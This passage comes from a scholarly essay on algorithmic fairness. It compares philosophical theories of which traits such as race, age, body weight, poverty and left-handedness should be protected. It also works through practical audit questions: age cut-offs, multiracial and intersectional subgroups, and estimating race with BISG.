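The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen looks at how society treats a trait rather than how people came to have it. In Holroyd's account of his book *Born Free and Equal?*, an employer commits direct group discrimination if they treat one candidate worse than another because only the first belongs, or seems to belong, to a particular socially salient group. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on discrimination quotes his definition of such a group as one that is "important to the structure of social interactions" in a wide range of settings.

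Race affects where people live, whom they marry and how the police treat them, while eye colour and, in most countries today, left-handedness do not. Religion is salient whether or not people can change it, so a criterion based on salience covers it.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, as Hellman (2014) notes in a review of *Born Free and Equal?*, and he gives more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. Salience does not explain the wrong, but it matters because such harms add up. Suppose that a woman applies to five lenders, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of approving her. She has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one loan. If one lender halves her chances because she is left-handed, the figure drops only to 95 per cent. If all five halve her chances because she is Black, it drops to 76 per cent.

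By this reasoning, if all five lenders bought the same model and it happened to mark down left-handed people, those applicants would lose at least as much, even though hardly anyone thinks about handedness. An auditor of a widely used model therefore can't assume that an obscure trait is harmless.

Explanations based on harm are also hard to apply when nobody ends up worse off. Sangiuliano describes a woman whose employer fires her out of sexism and hides his motive so well that nobody ever learns of it. She then finds a better-paid job, so she is better off and other women are no worse off, but most people would still say that the employer wronged her.

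### Distinctions that demean

Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that firing someone for being a woman is wrong because it demeans her. An act demeans someone when, in its social context, it expresses the view that they are not a moral equal, and the person who does it has power over them. What the act expresses depends on convention, not on the person's intentions. Employers have long used sex to treat women as inferior, so firing someone for being a woman carries that meaning. Firing people because of the number of syllables in their surnames would be arbitrary, but as Sangiuliano observes, it would not demean them. Traits acquire such a meaning through a history of mistreatment or current social disadvantage.

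Left-handed people do have a history of stigma. Well into the twentieth century, teachers in many countries forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, and "sinister" comes from the Latin for "left". Hellman could say that the meaning has since faded, but an auditor would then need a way to tell when a history has stopped mattering. That is hard to judge for age and body weight, because attitudes differ a lot between workplaces.

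The criterion does not depend on intentions, which software lacks, but it may still be hard to apply to software because it is unclear how a distinction can have a social meaning if nobody knows about it. If a model lowers Black applicants' scores through 400 weak correlations in their browsing histories, the applicants and the lender may both be unaware that it treats Black applicants differently. The lender's conduct is easier to call demeaning if an audit reveals this and the lender keeps using the model.

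### Disadvantage combined with immutability or a valuable choice

Khaitan (2015), in *A Theory of Discrimination Law*, sets two conditions for protecting a trait. First, the trait must divide people into groups with a substantial, lasting gap in advantage across many parts of life. Second, it must be either immutable or the expression of a valuable choice. Khaitan thinks the purpose of discrimination law is to narrow such gaps so that people are freer to live good lives, and he defends this as a liberal rather than an egalitarian aim.

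Religion qualifies for protection as a valuable choice, but left-handedness does not qualify because left-handed people are not much worse off than anyone else. Body weight and poverty both go with serious disadvantage, but they are weak candidates because people can in principle change them and few would call being fat or poor a valuable way of life. This result is uncomfortable because poor people would lose protection even though they are about as disadvantaged as any group can be.

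Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality*, objects to the word "valuable". A nightclub with degrading strip shows is not allowed to turn people away because of their race, and no judge asks whether getting in would have done them any good. She thinks it would be worse still for officials to assess a group's way of life, since other people have often ridiculed these groups' values. Khaitan could answer that judges need not assess this in each case, and he accepts that many incompatible ways of life are valuable. Moreau replies that this does not cover every way of life, and that even a group judged favorably has reason to resent being assessed. Her objection is stronger against companies than against courts, because a bank's data scientists should not be deciding whether Sikhism is a valuable choice.

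Foran's *Grounding unlawful discrimination* (2022) requires neither immutability nor group disadvantage. Foran asks whether the trait is generally morally irrelevant and whether people who have it are widely regarded as less than equal. The case for protecting body weight is much stronger under this test than under Khaitan's, because contempt for fat people is common and their weight has little to do with most decisions about them.

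### Three ways of failing to treat people as equals

Moreau doubts that any single reason covers every case. In her view, discrimination wrongs people by failing to treat them as equals, which it can do in any of three ways.

- **Subordination:** a group has less power and credibility than others and attracts more censure, in a society whose arrangements suit somebody else.
- **Loss of deliberative freedom:** people can't decide where to work or how to dress without constantly weighing up what one of their traits will cost them.
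- **Denial of a basic good:** someone goes without a thing they need in order to be, and be seen as, a full participant in society.

One of her examples of lost deliberative freedom is the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's rule, in force until the 1990s, that officers wear a Stetson at formal ceremonies. Nobody can wear a Stetson with a turban, so Sikhs could not join. Although the rule did not mention religion, it forced a Sikh who was considering a police career to count his faith as a disadvantage.

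A person who wonders before every interview, flight and medical appointment how others will react to their body weight has lost some deliberative freedom, whether or not they could lose weight. Poverty can deprive people of basic goods such as a bank account, without which it is hard to rent a flat or receive wages. Left-handed people have to use desks and machines designed for the right-handed. This resembles what Moreau calls a structural accommodation of the dominant group, but it doesn't lower left-handed people's standing.

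On this account, a list of protected grounds is only a rule of thumb. People often lose their freedom because of the listed traits, but someone can suffer the same wrong because of a trait that isn't listed. The account seems right, but it gives an auditor no rule for when to stop adding sensitive attributes.

Critics suspect that Moreau's three wrongs all reduce to subordination, because she defines basic goods as those people need for equal standing. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) compares accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, and finds that all of them explain algorithmic discrimination less well than textbook cases. He now shares Moreau's doubts about single explanations and thinks their prospects are bleak.

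### Anti-classification and anti-subordination

Much of this disagreement reflects two views of what rules against discrimination are for. On the anti-classification view, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by a trait that is irrelevant to the decision. A university therefore wrongs a Black student and a white student in the same way if it rejects either because of race. On the anti-subordination view, which the legal scholar Owen Fiss defended in 1976, discrimination is wrong because it keeps a group at the bottom of society, so a university may use race to improve the position of Black students. Moreau notes that many American judgments seem to rest on anti-classification, though scholars such as Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel argue that the judges were often also trying to end inequalities of status.

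Anti-classification and anti-subordination lead to different lists of protected characteristics. An anti-classification list should include handedness, eye colour and star sign, because they are irrelevant to almost every decision. Poverty has a weak claim to be on that list, at least for loans, because income affects whether people can repay. On an anti-subordination list, poverty comes near the top and left-handedness does not appear. Anti-classification lists also contain attributes, such as race, and a gap in either direction counts as a problem, while anti-subordination lists contain groups, such as Black people, and a gap counts only when they come off worse.

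Opposing classification and opposing subordination lead to different remedies. A developer who opposes classification will remove the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs, which usually leaves much of the gap between groups in place because proxies for the attribute remain. One who opposes subordination may need to use the attribute to close that gap.

Listing protected characteristics on anti-subordination grounds requires deciding which groups are subordinated, and a single statistic is not enough to decide this. Bian and You (2025) discuss the argument that Asian Americans should count as the privileged racial group because they earn more than white Americans, in the position paper *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*. They answer that a difference in income does not show that race caused it. Moreau's account of subordination gives a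 better answer because it includes power and stigma as well as money. Wang, for instance, mentions the stereotype of Asian Americans as perpetual foreigners, which a high salary does not remove.

### The five traits compared

Applied to a loan application in a rich country today, the criteria give roughly these results.

| Criterion | Race | Age | Body weight | Poverty | Left-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
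| People did not choose it | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Socially salient | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Demeaning, given history or current disadvantage | Yes | Sometimes | Probably | Sometimes | No longer |
| Group disadvantage, plus immutable or a valuable choice | Yes | Arguably | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Subordination, lost deliberative freedom or lost basic goods | Yes | Sometimes | Probably | Yes | Rarely |
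| Anti-classification (irrelevant to the decision) | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anti-subordination | Yes | Arguably | Probably | Yes | No |

Race meets every criterion, so an auditor can test for racial bias without deciding which criterion is right. Left-handedness meets only the two that don't depend on how society treats people. Poverty fits the criteria based on social treatment best, and those based on choice or relevance worst. For most of the criteria, it is unclear whether body weight qualifies, which may partly explain why few laws mention it.

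Whether to protect age is a difficult question because nearly everyone gets old. A rule that favours the middle-aged may treat people much the same over a whole lifetime, which weakens the objection to it if fairness is judged over whole lives. But having been favoured at 35 does little to help a woman who loses her job at 58 and can't find another.

### The view that fairness should cover every attribute

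Bian and You have heard colleagues and peer reviewers argue that fairness should apply to any attribute rather than a selected few, since a person could suffer because of their eye colour, their hair colour or what they eat. Some philosophers similarly hold that distinguishing people by any trait can be discrimination if the trait is irrelevant to the decision. For example, a restaurant owner who wants to make money has no more reason to turn away Scorpios than to turn away customers of a particular race. According to Pinto's *Arbitrariness as Discrimination* (2021), most legal systems nonetheless condemn irrelevant distinctions only when they rest on classic grounds such as race.

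However, irrelevance is a poor test for discrimination. An employer who picks between two candidates by tossing a coin relies on something irrelevant, but does not discriminate against the loser. Conversely, a restaurant owner with racist customers might lose money by hiring Black waiters. Race would then be relevant to his profits, but refusing to hire Black waiters would still be discrimination.

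Bian and You reply that a company does not discriminate by serving vegetarians different food, nor does a university by paying full professors more than assistant professors. They accuse people who call such things discrimination of deliberately neglecting the groups that really suffer. They also say that eye and hair colour often stand in for race or ethnicity.

The reply only partly succeeds. The examples show that some differences in treatment are justified, but a defender of the all-attributes view can accept that. The point about proxies doesn't apply to left-handedness, which is not a proxy for race. A stronger reply is that no useful model could pass a test on every attribute, so somebody has to decide which failures to fix first, and salience and disadvantage are reasonable grounds for deciding.

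One kind of fairness test seems to avoid the choice by having no groups. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly:

d_y(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ λ · d_x(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are two applicants, h gives each a score, d_x measures how different the applicants are, d_y measures how different their scores are, and λ limits how much the scores may differ relative to the difference between the applicants. With λ = 1, applicants who are 0.1 apart can have scores at most 0.1 apart. Someone has to define d_x. If the designer includes income and leaves out handedness, two applicants who differ only in handedness are at distance 0 and must get the same score, while a rich and a poor applicant may get quite different scores. The designer has then decided, without listing any protected characteristics, that lenders may penalise poverty but not left-handedness.

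### Why a test for one attribute may fail on another

Wang argues that an auditor who runs the same test on each chosen attribute should explicitly justify doing so, because racism, sexism and ageism work in different ways.

Her clearest example is a well-known benchmark for language models. Its designers collected 16 stereotypes, such as the idea that women should not work in science and technology, and applied each one to every group. The benchmark therefore treats "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the actual stereotype is that Asian people are good at maths. A model that rejected the sentence would score better for avoiding a prejudice that hardly anyone holds.

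Wang gives several other cases. The Bogardus social distance scale, a survey from the 1920s, measures prejudice partly by asking whether people would marry a member of another group. This works tolerably for race but less well for gender, since a heterosexual man who would marry a woman may still be sexist. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle insult, but the word usually isn't one when applied to members of other marginalised groups. Researchers often test for racial bias by changing the names in a text, and reviewers once asked Wang to repeat such an analysis for disability, although first names don't indicate whether someone is disabled. The test for age gaps in dating and lending compares people over 60 with younger people, although American employment law protects workers from age 40.

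Differences between characteristics affect what an auditor should look for and how to measure it. Wang imagines a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. For gender, the designers might check that it treats boys and girls alike. For race, identical treatment could be a mistake, because there is evidence that pupils do better with word problems that suit their culture and language. For age, the chatbot should keep its material suitable for teenagers without talking down to adults. Learning ability probably matters most, although it seldom appears in fairness datasets. Sexual orientation and marital status hardly matter in this case.

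Most of Wang's examples involve stereotypes and language. Her argument has less force for the lending model, because a 10-point gap in approval rates is arithmetically the same for any attribute. Wang accepts this and says that measures of pay gaps, for example, often transfer well between attributes. She sees a benefit in extending them to disability, where many people still assume that lower status reflects a natural inferiority. The explanation of a gap and the remedy for it transfer less easily.

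Her approach also shortens the list of attributes, because each one has to be justified for a particular task. This helps with a problem researchers often worry about, that combining attributes will produce more groups than they can handle. The lender could drop many attributes this way, but it would still need a moral view to decide whether to include poverty, because poverty is relevant to lending.

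### Which people a generative model should invent

When a model invents people, there are no applicants to compare, so the auditor must also decide what the right proportions would be. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six leading language models were each asked 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women. Women hold 33.0 per cent of such jobs and make up 49.8 per cent of the population, and an equal split would give them 50 per cent. The models exceeded all three figures, but the size of the gap depends on the figure used, so an auditor must choose a target before judging whether there is an error and how large it is.

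Zheng and colleagues argue that to defend a target, an evaluator must say what the test is for, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which data supply the numbers. For ordinary prompts, they count everyone who lives in the named country equally. They reject the current workforce as a default because it partly reflects discrimination and barriers to promotion, and because an invented executive doesn't have to resemble real ones. The current workforce would still be a reasonable target for someone who wanted to simulate it.

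They also favor giving equal weight to people rather than to categories. Suppose a country records two religions, and a model is supposed to assign each to half of the characters it depicts. If statisticians then split the smaller religion into two denominations, without anyone changing faith, its members would go from half of the characters to two-thirds.

The choice of target strongly affects the results. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 characters from the six models, covering 12 countries or regions and six roles. They scored how far the mix of race, religion and sexual orientation was from the target, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The models scored between 0.508 and 0.606 when the target was based on population figures. Switching to equal shares for each category changed the score for a typical combination of place and role by about 0.3. The main results come from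 prompts that told the models to state these attributes, so they may not reflect everyday use. Zheng and colleagues don't call the models unfair, because that would require a further argument that unfairness consists of distance from this target.

The rule of giving each person equal weight doesn't determine which attributes should count. About a tenth of people are left-handed, so the reasoning behind a proportional target for race also implies that about a tenth of invented executives should be left-handed. If that target seems pointless but the one for race does not, there must be some further reason for the difference, and the most likely reasons are salience and a history of exclusion.

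Image generators raise the same problem. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, found that over two-thirds of the images for prompts such as "doctor" and "CEO" showed people with light skin. Their tool lets users pick a target, such as an even spread of skin tones or a country's actual statistics, and rewrites the prompts to match. They do not claim to know which target is correct. Their method makes the choice visible, which improves on a hidden default, but it leaves the decision to the user, who may have no connection with the people in the pictures.

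### Who should decide

Regoli and colleagues think that society should choose which groups to protect, and that until it does, a demand for fair algorithms is almost meaningless. They note that after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers who studied educational and employment tests devised many statistical definitions of fairness. By the late 1970s that work had mostly stopped, probably in part because nobody had agreed on the ethical and legal principles behind it.

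Legislators have the best claim to set a minimum list of protected characteristics, because voters can remove them from office and their laws bind every lender, including those that would rather not check for discrimination. But the groups that most need protection often have the fewest votes. Legislators also can't anticipate every use of a model, and they won't debate which characteristics an algebra chatbot should be checked for.

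Developers know the task and the data, but Bian and You have met computer scientists who say that deciding who is disadvantaged is not their job because they lack the expertise. Bian and You answer that no reviewer would excuse a researcher for skipping experiments they didn't know how to run. That is a good reason for developers to study the social context of their work, but it does not give them the authority to decide who is disadvantaged. A company also has an interest in choosing attributes on which its model looks good.

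The people affected often know best how a trait disadvantages them. Moreau's objection to officials who judge other people's ways of life also supports letting those people speak for themselves. However, a company can consult only the groups it has already thought of. It could invite campaigners for fat people to a meeting, but people who get lower scores from a model because of how they scroll through a website don't know that they have anything in common.

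Sharing the decision seems better than giving all of it to any one of them. Legislators could set the attributes that everyone must test, and developers could add others that suit the task and publish their reasons for including or omitting them. People outside the company could then challenge those reasons. The lender with five gaps could defend leaving poverty off its list by showing how closely income predicts repayment, and critics could dispute the figures. The lender would find it much harder to explain why it had done nothing about body weight.

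## Dividing an attribute into groups and assigning people to them

After a lender decides to test its model for fairness by age, sex and race, someone still has to decide where each group begins and ends, and then assign every applicant to a group, often without asking them.

### Where to cut age

Most group fairness metrics compare categories, and age is a number, so an auditor has to choose a cut-off. One option is 40, the age from which American employment law protects workers. Another is 62, the age from which applicants count as elderly under the regulation that implements the credit statute. Researchers often use a much lower cut-off. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, for example, divides the people in the German credit dataset at 25 by default and treats the younger group as disadvantaged.

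The choice of age cut-off can reverse the result. A lender with 100 applicants in each of five age bands might approve 40 of those under 30, 60 of those in their thirties, 70 in their forties, 60 in their fifties and 40 of those aged 60 or over.

| Cut-off | Approval rate below it | Approval rate from that age up | Who is behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 57.5% | Younger applicants, by 17.5 points |
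| 40 | 50% | 56.7% | Younger applicants, by 6.7 points |
| 60 | 57.5% | 40% | Older applicants, by 17.5 points |

The lender favours middle-aged people, which is visible when all five age bands are compared but not when people are split at a single age. However, with 100 people in each band, every rate has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points.

American appeals courts disagree about whether an age discrimination claim can rest on harm to a subgroup of workers over 40. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit let workers over 50 argue that layoffs had hit them harder than younger colleagues, even if workers over 40 as a whole had done no worse. Three other circuits had refused such claims. The Third Circuit's view makes more sense for an audit, because otherwise an employer that hires many 42-year-olds can hide its refusal to hire anyone over 60.

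Meding and Hagendorff advise choosing the attributes before looking at the results. The same advice applies to age bands, since trying every cut-off from 19 to 80 would require 62 tests.

### People with more than one race

Multiracial people don't fit neatly into separate groups, as the census form showed. When many members of a group tick two races, the rule for counting them can matter more than the model. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of applicants who ticked only White, 16 of the 40 who ticked only American Indian, and 36 of the 60 who ticked both. The approval rate for American Indians is 40 per cent if the group includes only those who ticked that race alone, and 52 per cent if it also includes those who ticked both. The White rate is 60 per cent whether or not it includes those who ticked both, so the gap between the groups is either 20 or 8 percentage points, depending on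 where they are counted.

If the auditor counts only the 40 people who ticked American Indian alone, the approval rate for American Indians is 40 per cent and the gap is 20 points. Counting all 100 raises the rate to 52 per cent and shrinks the gap to 8 points. The auditor could also count each person who ticked both boxes as half a member of each group. This gives a rate of 48.6 per cent, but that figure is hard to interpret because no loan officer treats an applicant as half a member of a group.

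Which figure to use depends on what the auditor is looking for. If loan officers judge by appearance and take most of the 60 for white, the 20-point gap better reflects what happens to the people they recognise as American Indian. But an auditor who leaves out the 60 has also decided that they are not American Indian enough to count, and many of them would object. The auditor can easily publish both figures.

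### Gaps that appear only in combination

Testing two attributes separately can miss a gap that affects people with a particular combination of the two, as in David Parris's pension case. In this example, a lender has 400 applicants.

| | Young | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Women | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both sexes | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

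The gaps by sex and by age are both zero, yet young men are 40 points ahead of young women (margin of error about ±13 points). A statistical model with one term for sex and one for age would also miss this difference, because each effect averages out to zero, so the model needs another term for the combination of sex and age.

The computer scientist Michael Kearns and his colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a chosen result. Their example, which Kong (2022) quotes in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, is a model that approves only Black men and white women.

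Real cases are rarely so symmetrical. The best known is Buolamwini and Gebru's test of commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that predicts gender from photographs of faces. As *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* notes, they grouped people by skin tone because racial labels are unstable. Kong, who calls the darker-skinned group Black and the lighter-skinned group white, gives error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, 0.7 to 12.0 per cent for darker-skinned men, 1.7 to 7.1 per cent for lighter-skinned women and at most 0.3 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Separate tests for sex and skin tone would have found a problem, but would have understated how bad it was for darker-skinned women.

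Kearns and colleagues proposed testing a large collection of subgroups at once. In their version of demographic parity, every subgroup g in the collection must satisfy

P(g) × | P(Ŷ = 1 | g) − P(Ŷ = 1) | ≤ γ

P(g) is the subgroup's share of all applicants, the term in vertical bars is the distance between its approval rate and the overall rate, and γ (gamma) is the largest violation the auditor will accept. In the table, young men make up a quarter of applicants and their approval rate is 20 points above the overall rate, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The other three subgroups have the same violation, while the violation for men as a whole is 0.5 × 0 = 0. With γ set at 0.02, the model passes for sex and age separately but fails for all four combinations of the two.

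To avoid checking every subgroup one by one, Kearns and colleagues train a second program to search for the subgroup with the largest violation. They restrict the search to subgroups that a fairly simple rule can describe.

Multiplying by P(g) gives small groups less weight. If a lender approves half of all applicants but refuses everyone from a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants, the violation is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the model passes easily. The statistical reason for this weighting is that rates for small groups vary a lot by chance. But a group may be small in the data because lenders or employers have kept its members away.

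### How finely to split

Kong, a philosopher, thinks that anyone who defines fairness as equal rates across subgroups must either keep splitting groups until only individuals remain or stop somewhere and be accused of stopping arbitrarily.

People cannot be split by ever more attributes, because n yes-or-no attributes produce 2ⁿ subgroups, and 30 attributes produce more than a billion. Subgroups become too small for precise estimates well before that. Eight attributes would divide the 6,172 defendants in ProPublica's main COMPAS analysis into 256 subgroups with an average of 24 people each, and a rate of 50 per cent among 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

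To show why it is also hard to stop dividing groups, Kong imagines a company whose hiring model learned from 25 years of applications. The company rarely promoted Asian women, so the model marks them down. It also marks down Asian men who are US citizens and studied on the West Coast, because few of them did well at the company, while Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees did. The company could protect the West Coast graduates too, or it could decide that their record was a coincidence, but it can't determine which to do from the numbers alone.

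Kearns and colleagues consider only subgroups that are large enough for reliable statistics. Kong calls this another form of gerrymandering, since it leaves out people who are scarce in the data because of discrimination. Considering only legally protected attributes can also leave people out, because legislators and courts recognised sexual orientation and gender identity only recently.

Some groups can't be measured because the data has no category for them. Kong cites the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock's account of going through American airport scanners as a nonbinary person, someone who is neither simply a man nor a woman. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and the scanner flags part of Costanza-Chock's body as an anomaly whichever one the operator presses. If the scanner's records don't include nonbinary as a value, nobody can compare false alarms for nonbinary passengers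 with those for others.

Kong partly resolves this dilemma by offering a reason to choose some subgroups over others, since a choice is arbitrary only if there is no good reason for it. Intersectionality, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named, concerns how racism, sexism and other kinds of oppression combine, and a subgroup matters when they combine against its members. By that standard, the company's list should include Asian women but not West Coast graduates, unless someone finds that the company's managers are biased against those graduates.

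A small sample leaves an auditor unsure how a group is being treated, but it is a bad reason to decide that the group doesn't deserve protection. If a lender approved 2 of 9 applicants from the group, the auditor can report that figure, say that it proves little, and look for complaints or several more years of data.

Kong also doubts that equal rates are enough, even for the right subgroups. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy PhD programme and a third of each group get in, the result is 10 white men and 1 Black woman, in a field white men already dominate. Kong would admit two or all three of the Black women. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard, American universities generally can't favour applicants by race. Parity also means little in very small groups, because admitting one more Black woman in this example would raise their rate by 33 percentage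 points.

### Who says what race someone is

A person's race can differ depending on who is asked. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* adapts a list of what the sociologist Wendy Roth calls the dimensions of race, with the purposes each one suits.

| Dimension | How researchers record it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question about how people see themselves | Voting, political movements, friendships |
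| Self-classification | A form with boxes to tick | Population change, rates of disease |
| Observed race, from appearance | An observer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, from interaction | An observer's judgement once they know the person's accent, language or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | Asking "What race do most people think you are?" | Whether people feel discriminated against |
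| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair texture and other features | Much the same as observed race, without fixed categories |

Picking the wrong dimension of race can hide discrimination. Suppose 100 applicants call themselves American Indian, but loan officers take 40 of them for white. The officers approve 60 per cent of the people they see as white and 30 per cent of those they see as American Indian. Grouped by self-classification, American Indians have an approval rate of 42 per cent, 18 percentage points below white applicants. Grouped by observed race, the gap is 30 points, which is the actual difference in how the officers treat the people they see as white and those they see as American Indian.

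The figure of 18 still correctly describes how people who identify as American Indian fare with this lender, and a tribal government might care about that most. Someone investigating the loan officers needs the other figure. An online lender has no officers who see applicants, so the closest equivalent would be the race a stranger would guess from a name and address.

The dimensions are also not independent of the things researchers want to study. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* cites evidence that people's self-identified race can change with their arrest record and class position. The sociologist Pamela Oliver found that records within a single Wisconsin jurisdiction can list different races for the same person. If an arrest makes someone more likely to identify as Black, part of the racial gap in arrests comes from how people are classified.

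### Whether face datasets agree

Datasets of faces usually contain observed race, because the people who label the pictures have only the pictures to judge from. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether different datasets use the same racial categories in the same way. A program trained on a dataset's labels learns how that dataset sorts people, so Khan and Fu trained programs on different datasets and compared how they classified faces.

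The datasets had similar racial categories but different boundaries between them, and some categories were consistently less stable than others. Khan and Fu also found signs that the labels followed stereotypes, so members of an ethnic group who didn't look typical of a race could be left out of it. Some of the disagreement between the programs may come from differences in lighting and pose between the datasets' photographs. But a developer who tests software on "Asian" faces from one dataset can't assume the result holds for "Asian" faces from another.

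### Why lenders often have to guess

American lenders often have no data on applicants' race because the law forbids them to collect it. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed trace how this came about in *Awareness in Practice* (2020). The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, while the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act largely stop other lenders from asking. Regulators feared that lenders who knew applicants' race would discriminate. The Federal Reserve twice considered letting these lenders collect the data voluntarily and decided against it in 2003.

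Lenders that want to test themselves for discrimination are an exception. If an applicant declines to answer, these lenders, like mortgage lenders, may judge the applicant's race and sex from their appearance and surname. A column labeled "self-reported" can therefore contain many guesses made by lenders.

Bogen and colleagues note that collecting the data did not lead to the feared abuse in mortgage lending, and that supporters of collection credited the data with exposing biased decisions. Lending to minority and lower-income areas rose after the data became public, though it is hard to say how much of the rise the data caused. The evidence favours collection but is not conclusive.

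### Estimating race from surname and address

When nobody has recorded race, American auditors mostly use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which researchers developed to study healthcare. Filling in a missing attribute with an estimate like this is called imputation. BISG combines two census tables, one showing the racial make-up of people with each surname and the other showing where members of each racial group live. Osoba, He and colleagues give the formula in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), a description of how the professional networking site LinkedIn tests its software:

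P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g a small area. The sum Σ runs over all groups r′, so the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. This is Bayes' rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Take a world with two groups, A and B.

1. Among people with the applicant's surname, 30 per cent belong to A and 70 per cent to B.
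2. The chance that a member of A lives in the applicant's area is 0.0004. For a member of B it is 0.0001.
3. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00012 for A and 0.7 × 0.0001 = 0.00007 for B.
4. The estimate for A is 0.00012 ÷ (0.00012 + 0.00007), or about 63 per cent.

Based on the surname alone, the person was more likely to belong to B. But members of A are four times as likely to live in the area, which is enough to make A the more likely group.

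The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group, which is often false. For example, the LinkedIn system uses six categories, one of which combines all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, but an Asian American called Nguyen is more likely to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood than one called Patel. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that accuracy varies with age and that the categories are narrow. The system also relies on tables from the 2010 census. If the 2030 census drops its race question, as the Census Bureau has proposed, methods like BISG will have to keep using old tables or find another source.

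### Using the estimate without labelling anyone

An auditor could put everyone with an estimate above 50 per cent in group A. Osoba and colleagues don't assign anyone a race. They let each person count towards every group in proportion to the estimate, so the applicant above counts as 0.63 of a member of A and 0.37 of a member of B. For approvals, the rate for group j is

Σ P(Rᵢ = j) × Ŷᵢ ÷ Σ P(Rᵢ = j)

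where P(Rᵢ = j) is the estimated chance that person i belongs to group j, and Ŷᵢ is 1 if the model approved them.

Weighting is usually the better method, but it can also mislead. Suppose 100 applicants live in North, where 80 per cent belong to A, and 100 live in South, where 20 per cent do. An auditor who knows only their addresses estimates each applicant's chance of belonging to A as 80 per cent in North and 20 per cent in South. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 80 of the 100 applicants with an 80 per cent estimate belong to A.

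| What the lender does | True gap between A and B | Gap if everyone gets the likelier label | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 40% of people from North and 60% from South, whatever their race | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |
| Approves 40% of A and 60% of B, wherever they live | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |

When the lender reacts only to address, weighting measures the gap exactly and labelling exaggerates it. When the lender reacts to race itself, both methods understate the gap, weighting more so. Weighting therefore works well for a model that sees only the information behind the estimate, but badly for loan officers who meet applicants face to face, where one might most suspect prejudice.

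A company might accept such errors because few of its users have reported their race. By LinkedIn's own figures, about 6 per cent of its American members have told it their race or ethnicity, and those who chose to answer may not resemble the rest. Osoba and colleagues tried to correct for this self-selection and got the direction of the bias right but not its size. They combine the answers with BISG estimates, after a program has falsified some of the answers at random. With six categories and a privacy setting ε (epsilon) of 2, for instance, the program would keep the true answer with probability e² ÷ (e² + 5), or about 60 per cent, and otherwise replace it with one of the other five. Nobody who saw a single record could then be sure of that member's race, but averages over many members would remain usable.

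One team at LinkedIn holds these estimates and another holds the results of the software being tested. They exchange encrypted tables, compute the totals without decrypting individual records, and then delete the records. Since this system is in regular use, privacy is no longer a good reason for a large company not to measure anything. Smaller companies may not have the engineering skills to do the same.

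The estimates become much more dangerous when someone uses them to make decisions about individuals. In 2013 two American agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department, found that the car lender Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The bureau had no record of who those borrowers were, so it used BISG to decide who should get a share of the $80 million settlement. According to Bogen and colleagues, some white borrowers received cheques by mistake. If a thousand people each have an estimated 63 per cent chance of belonging to a group, the estimate can be accurate for them as a whole, but assigning all of them to the group would misclassify about 370.

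### Whether anyone should predict gender

Many transgender people and scholars hold that software should not decide anyone's gender, however accurate its predictions are. Yet researchers have used such predictions to find discrimination against women. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026), Dong and Wang try to account for both the objection and this use by separating two questions.

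Legitimacy concerns authority. In Dong and Wang's sense, a prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Validity concerns whether a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. If a repressive state sorted its citizens with perfect accuracy in order to persecute some of them, its classification would be valid but not legitimate.

Critics argue that all gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree. It misgenders people, treating them as a gender they are not. It strengthens the expectation that women have certain faces or names, and it usually offers only two labels. The scholar Os Keyes calls a trans-inclusive version of gender prediction "a contradiction in terms", because even a correct guess treats gender as something an outsider can read from a photograph.

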